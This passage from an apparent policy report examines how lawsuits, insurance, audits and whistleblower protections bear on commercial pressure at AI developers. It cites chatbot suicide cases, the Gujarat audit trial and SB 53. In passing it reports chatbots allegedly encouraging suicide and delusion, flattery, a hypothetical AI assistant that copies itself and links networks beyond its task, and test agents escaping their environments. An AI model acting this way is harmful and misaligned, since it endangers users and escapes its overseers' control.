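Employees can sometimes tell outsiders about such unpublished work, but they may lose a lot by doing so. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that the companies' unusual governance structures were not enough to change this. They asked developers for four things:

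- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories wanted these promises partly because whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them involved legal conduct. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

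The number of signatures does not measure how many employees shared these concerns. Some who agreed may have been afraid to sign, and those who disagreed had little reason to write their own letter. A much longer list would not solve the problem, because people may sign for other reasons. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter threatening to leave, but they had shares at stake and their colleagues could see who had signed. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would give a better estimate of how common a concern is, if people trusted the anonymity.

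A single employee can still provide valuable evidence of what happened inside a company, especially if messages or other witnesses support the account. For example, employees revealed the Slack discussion of ChatGPT's flattery that OpenAI's report had left out. Most of the Delphi experts lacked this inside knowledge. One predicted that competition would push companies to release models they knew to be harmful, but based this on how car and chemical manufacturers had behaved.

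Witnesses have a harder time showing that pressure caused a particular harm. Another Delphi expert considered competition a major factor in the death of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, reasoning that developers want chatbots to keep people talking. That is plausible, but the expert gave no evidence about any decision at OpenAI. Even an employee who had heard a manager cancel a safety test because of a rival's launch could testify only to the pressure and the decision. Someone would still have to show what the test would have found, whether the company would have acted on it, and whether that would have prevented the harm.

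## Does liability change what companies do?

Someone who sues an AI developer usually has to prove that a decision by the company caused the harm. Few of the employees or experts who describe commercial pressure can prove this. If the lawsuit succeeds, the company pays and its rivals learn what a similar decision might cost them. Economists therefore treat liability as a price on carelessness.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

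Most people who sue over an accidental injury have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this, under which a defendant is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size.

Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. If a crisis-detection system would prevent all of that harm, a company would be negligent to skip it at a cost of $3 million, but not at $6 million. Most precautions remove only part of a risk. If the $3 million system cut the chance from 5% to 1%, it would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so skipping it would still be negligent. Spending another $2 million to cut the chance to 0.5% would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm,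 so a company could decline to do so without being negligent.

Under strict liability, but not under negligence, a company that has taken every due precaution must still pay for the harm that remains, here $1 million a year. Both rules make the first system worth buying, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to release the chatbot. If the chatbot earns $600,000 a year after safety costs, a company would release it under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would lose $400,000 a year.

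Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from products with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. American courts describe it as strict, but people who challenge a design often have to show that a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, so much of the Hand formula still applies. Product liability generally excludes services and ideas, so lawyers argue about whether a chatbot is a product.

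### Four ways the charge shrinks

In the two-developer game, a company that went fast did 4 units of harm to outsiders, and a charge above 3 made both companies careful. Suppose this harm is a one-in-ten chance that outsiders lose 40. If courts always made the company pay in full, its expected charge would be 4.

| Weakness | Example | Expected charge | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is judgment-proof | It has only 15 to pay with | 1.5 | Both go fast |
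| Victims cannot prove causation | They succeed in one case in four | 1 | Both go fast |
| A contract shifts the loss | Users bear 40% of it | 2.4 | Each does the opposite of its rival |
| The law grants immunity | Nobody can sue | 0 | Both go fast |

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. If a company can lose at most $15 million, liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $40 million loss than a $15 million one. The largest AI developers can afford ordinary lawsuits, and Anthropic's cash reserves would cover any likely award for a single death. But the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no developer could pay for a disaster of that size.

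Causation may become harder to prove as AI agents work together. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes copies of itself and consults agents built by other companies, and one of them connects his network to a defence contractor's. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and no company accepts responsibility for the rest. Arbel and colleagues propose legal entities run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people, so that a court could trace each action to an owner. Victims would then have someone to sue, but the owner might be unable to pay.

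OpenAI's terms have limited what it owes a user to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, though courts often refuse to apply such limits to deaths and injuries. The terms offer even less protection against claims by outsiders, because contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. Both estates have sued OpenAI, and a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the two cases were different enough to continue separately, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate can argue that she did not agree to OpenAI's terms, even if her son did.

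### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to chatbots playing characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

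Garcia alleged that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had held sexualised conversations with her son and encouraged him to kill himself. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she argued that the companies should be strictly liable when foreseeable use harms minors. The defendants replied that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered what its chatbots wrote.

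Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. She left that question open, and other courts do not have to follow her, so the decision is less final than the headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests.

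No court will now decide these questions in Garcia's case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement may have cost the defendants a great deal, but a competitor that doesn't know the amount can't use it to estimate its own expected liability.

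Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats. AI CERTs, a training company, presents this as a response to scrutiny after Setzer's death. But by then Character.AI also faced a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. The lawsuit over Setzer's death probably contributed to the change, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the inquiry and the new law.

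### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. They also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, the cost of precaution in the Hand formula was small, because OpenAI had already built much of what it needed.

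OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had told ChatGPT about having suicidal thoughts years before he began using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals could help either side, because they are evidence both that OpenAI had a safeguard and that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

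Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice on suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act. If courts accepted OpenAI's argument about its terms, the users who most need a safeguard would bear the loss, and OpenAI would have less reason to provide one.

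In February 2026 a California judge grouped Raine with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is protected speech. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to be added to the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

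OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It later added parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, which Thubron describes as a result of the lawsuit. He adds that OpenAI relaxed its limits on other conversations about mental health a month after the suicide restriction. The timing is good evidence that the suit affected the company, but weaker evidence for the kind of deterrence the Hand formula describes, because OpenAI acted long before any court could make it pay and may have been responding mainly to the publicity.

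### What American courts have still to decide

In October 2026, OpenAI again argued that ChatGPT is not a product, this time in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company also said it was not liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

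The free speech argument has a strong precedent. In 1988, two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms that a published guide had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. An appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because writers who feared such suits might stop writing about anything practical. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* from FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, uses the case to argue that developers facing broad liability will stop their chatbots from giving useful advice. A developer pays for the one answer in a million that causes an injury but earns very little from the others, so it may restrict its chatbot more than the public would want. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, adds that if the First Amendment covers chatbots' output, it would probably defeat most of these liability claims.

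Plaintiffs answer that they are suing over design, not words. This argument worked against social media companies in June 2026, when a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge cited substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The distinction between design and words is harder to apply to chatbots, because a court can consider endless scrolling separately from the posts, but a chatbot's flattery exists only in what it writes. Age checks and automatic cut-offs are easier to treat as design.

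Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the immunity fits it poorly, and the two legislators who wrote the section have said it does not cover generative AI. Higher courts have not settled the question, and a developer might claim protection for an answer that mostly repeats another website.

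Plaintiffs can get past the first stage of a lawsuit with thin evidence. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation after its AI falsely described him as a criminal and a sexual abuser. He alleged that 2,843,917 people had seen false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in July 2026 because at that stage she had to read the alleged facts in his favour, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains. Early rulings like hers and Conway's expose a company to legal costs and the disclosure of embarrassing documents, but they do not establish that it did anything wrong.

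States have avoided some of these difficulties by suing under consumer protection laws, because a state that proves a company misled customers generally does not have to prove what caused a particular death. In October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). California has separately sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the main AI developers face, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

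### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers an injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or certain losses of property or data can claim compensation without proving negligence. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

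The directive also addresses two of the four weaknesses. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. But they can still escape it by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help developers whose models behave in ways nobody expected. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who was refused a loan by biased software.

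A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Each country's own rules on fault still apply to those claims.

### Charging for disasters before they happen

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told developers in September 2026 to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Arbel, Tokson and Lin take nearly the opposite view in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that existing legal doctrines are poorly suited to highly capable AI and that regulators should oversee its development before it does harm. Shavell's problem supports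 their view for the worst cases, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could never pay the damages.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to keep using liability. Weil would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. If a system caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would also award punitive damages on top of compensation, to make the developer pay for the risk it had taken.

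For example, suppose a careless release brings a 10% chance of an accident costing $50 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The disaster's expected cost is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. To make the company pay for that risk through the smaller accidents, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to each $50 million award, because only one careless release in ten leads to such an accident. The company's expected bill would then be $105 million, equal to the total expected harm.

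The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the right punitive award would be $100 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and this one is 20 times. Such large penalties would give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents or settle them quietly. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, there will be no smaller accident to sue over first. Weil's proposal would work best for dangers that produce repeated, visible warnings, as the escapes from test environments did in 2026.

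### What insurers cover and exclude

An insurer can make a company pay for a risk before anyone is hurt, but this helps only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. In the two-developer game, charging a careful developer 1 and a careless one 5 would make both companies careful, because carelessness would add 4 to the premium. If the insurer charges everyone 3, neither company gains anything by being careful.

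Many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. The main worry, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon, is that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a fault in one widely used model.

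Insurers do sell cover for narrower risks that they can measure. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A business can use such a policy for a customer service chatbot, whose error rate is easy to check. Frontier developers have had less success getting cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of the $1 billion award in the example of Weil's proposal.

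### Evidence from doctors and nuclear plants

Lawsuits against AI developers are too recent to show whether liability makes their products safer. Medicine has a longer record, and American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, so their effects can be compared. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod compared birth records from 1989 to 2001. When states capped damages for pain and suffering, doctors performed more caesareans and mothers had more complications. The threat of larger awards had apparently discouraged some harmful operations.

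Another reform had the opposite effect. Many states had allowed a patient to collect a whole award from any one defendant, usually the one with the most money. When states limited this rule, both caesareans and complications became less common, which Currie and MacLeod attribute to doctors bearing more of the cost of their own mistakes. How an award is divided among defendants can matter as much as its size. The question of who pays also arises when a developer, a cloud company and the business that deploys a model all contribute to an injury.

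Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) reached a less favourable conclusion about liability in *Defensive Medicine*. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, as could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber used the closure of hospitals on military bases to separate the effect of this immunity from patients' choice of hospital. Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the care doctors provide under threat of a lawsuit is wasted.

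The two studies are compatible, because liability can prevent harmful operations and also encourage useless tests. The AI equivalent of a useless test would be a chatbot's refusal to answer a harmless medical question, which FIRE predicts. Doctors usually have insurance whose price depends little on their own record, and in military hospitals the government pays the damages. A developer that pays its own damages and can change a product for hundreds of millions of users at once should respond to liability more strongly than a doctor, both by preventing more harm and by refusing more harmless questions.

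Nuclear power is closer to the catastrophic case. The United States has capped the industry's liability since 1957. A plant's owner must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. This gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety. But beyond the first $500 million, an owner pays the same for its own accident as for a competitor's, so this part of the scheme does little to reward its own caution. American plants have avoided a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but that record doesn't show how the cap affected safety, because federal inspectors supervise every plant and an owner would lose a very valuable reactor in a serious accident.

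Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability. Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the company had not built defences against one by March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the reactors. The company could not pay all the compensation, so the government had to finance much of it. Unlimited liability did not prevent the accident, even though the company had far more to lose than most. This is only one case, and reactors differ from AI models, but it matches Shavell's prediction that raising the legal limit adds little incentive to take care once the possible damage exceeds what a company owns.

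## Do audits, inspection and protected disclosure work?

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Auditors, inspectors and employees can find a danger earlier, but an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to overlook its problems. The best evidence on how to change that incentive comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

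| | Ordinary audits | New audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | A second team repeated a random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

The ordinary fee did not cover the roughly 40,000 rupees it cost to fully audit a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported. Under the new system, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors had, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

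Late in the trial, the researchers also sent checkers to some plants under the old system. Ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the checkers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the ordinary auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest firms.

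The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

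Plants had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. This explains why the dirtiest plants cut pollution most. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more truthful auditors might not have reduced pollution.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the changes support one another. An auditor the plant can replace still gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checks the readings. An auditor chosen at random cannot do the job if the fee does not cover the laboratory tests.

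Increasing inspections alone did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a related trial that doubled the rate of inspections and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The paper estimates that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

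Pollution is easier to check than the safety of an AI model because two teams can put the same instrument in the same chimney. Two honest evaluators testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may use different questions and software, and reach different conclusions. A second team could still use the first team's records to repeat some of its tests. This would reveal tests that the first team had not run properly, but not dangers that neither team had thought to test for.

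### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City began requiring employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices.

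The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a program only if the employer relies on the program's score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, has no such software, or concluded that the law doesn't apply because people still make the decisions. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

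Employers also have a good reason not to post a bad result, because rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's rate is 84% of the men's. Federal agencies generally treat a figure below 80% as evidence of possible discrimination, although the city's law sets no pass mark. The fine for posting nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

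Even a posted audit can mislead. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many omitted applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose another 40 people in the example did not state their sex, and the software advanced 10 of the 20 men among them but only 2 of the 20 women. With these applicants included, the women's rate would be 73% of the men's, but the employer could leave them out and still publish 84%. Most of the audits looked acceptable under the 80% rule, but the paper showed that missing data could often hide a figure below 80%.

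The city's consumer and worker protection agency waited for complaints, but applicants could hardly complain about software they did not know an employer was using. When state auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' posted audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

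The agency has since promised to improve, and a new commissioner has taken a harder line. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. It mentions the hiring law but lists no penalty under it. The DoorDash case shows that the agency can impose large costs on a technology company when the agency has clear duties to enforce and evidence that the company broke them.

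### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

Regulators sometimes let a company's own employees do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises aircraft makers' staff to carry out many safety checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most officials could, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. But the manufacturer still pays them and influences their careers.

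Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the new model, and drawing attention to MCAS made such training more likely.

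*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this result but did not pass it on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

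In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airlines would need, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. The FAA had not delegated this decision to Boeing, but its officials still relied on the company for information. Moving a decision from a company to a regulator therefore helps only if the regulator can test what the company tells it. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work.

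### What the law requires of AI developers

Most current rules for frontier developers rely on each company to describe its own risks. The table lists the main duties and omits the many exceptions.

| Rule | Main duties | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
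| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
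| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody with legal power to do so | None |

Developers' safety promises used to be voluntary, but under California's law a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own published framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). However, the developer writes the framework. If it promises to stop training at a certain level of danger, it takes a legal risk that it could have avoided by promising only to consider stopping. The law may therefore discourage developers from making strict promises.

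Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A single penalty is too small to outweigh much commercial pressure, though the state could penalise several violations at once, and bad publicity could cost a developer more than the fine.

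The state receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send it a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the National Law Review. These summaries could reveal a danger before a company releases a model. But developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 does not require an outside auditor to check them. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the attorney general can also seek penalties for false or misleading statements, but someone must first discover that a statement is false.

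Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with annual sales of $68 billion could face a fine of about $2 billion. These powers are closer to those of Gujarat's regulator, which could both check plants and punish violators, but the Commission has had only a few months to use them.

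Few other governments have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were legally binding, and only the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations. Governments had set up bodies to study AI models, but almost none could act on what they found.

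Reporting rules can also miss the warnings that come before a disaster. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU's rules and found that neither requires developers to report near misses or lets regulators combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If ten test agents escape their environments and do no serious harm, a regulator may hear about none of them. Pilots and air traffic controllers routinely report near misses because the same fault may cause a fatal accident next time.

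The White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes an outside auditor but is voluntary. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could still be useful if a company let it publish unwelcome findings, but a company that dislikes the findings can leave the accord without breaking any law.

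There has been little enforcement to judge so far. The RAISE Act's main duties have not taken effect, and California's first yearly summaries of incidents and employees' reports are not due until 2027, according to ZwillGen. Those summaries will be anonymized and combine information from several developers, so readers may be unable to tell which company had a problem or whether the company fixed it.

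### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026). An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with access comparable to an employee's, could watch a company make decisions instead of relying on the documents it later selects. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood reviewed only the week of the Hugging Face breach, whereas an evaluator already working there might have learned of the warnings in May and June.

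The Gujarat trial suggests asking who chooses the evaluators in such an arrangement, who can dismiss them and who checks their work. If the developer does all three, an evaluator who objects too often will probably lose access. Paying evaluators from another source solves only part of the problem. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. An evaluator with a legal right to keep its access and to report to a regulator would have less reason to be lenient.

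Close ties to a company can also bias evaluators who are trying to be honest. Evaluators and safety researchers work in a small field, and some have worked for the companies they assess or may want to later. Someone who spends months with a company's staff may come to accept their view of what is normal. But the same experience helps evaluators understand the systems, so barring everyone with ties to a developer would rule out many of the people best able to find faults. Rotating evaluators and having another team repeat some of their work would reduce the bias without losing their expertise.

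Developers have also proposed wider schemes. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Elon Musk suggested that developers review one another's advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private organisation that supervises American brokers, but a federal agency oversees it and must approve most of its rules.

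If leading developers write the tests, they could protect themselves from newcomers by choosing tests that their own models already pass. Under peer review, a developer could delay a rival's product by raising doubtful objections, or approve a careless release in the hope of similar treatment later. These risks are reasons to give an independent regulator the final decision and to exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, but they do not show that developers would be safer without outside scrutiny.

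### Protection for employees

Even a good evaluator may need an employee to point out where to look. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. This protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover a salesperson who learns that the company misled a customer about safety.

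According to the National Law Review, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. These requirements meet part of what *A Right to Warn* asked for, but they do not give employees the independent expert body it requested. The reporting provisions also do not protect someone who takes a concern straight to a journalist.

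An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but under SB 53 a court can only order the company to do or stop doing something and to pay the employee's legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Suppose a developer dismisses a researcher who would have received $2 million in shares the following year. She might get her job back, but SB 53 does not provide damages for what she lost. Other laws may, particularly if she reported something illegal.

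There is better evidence from finance on whether protecting and rewarding whistleblowers makes a difference. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the cases revealed by someone outside top management, employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

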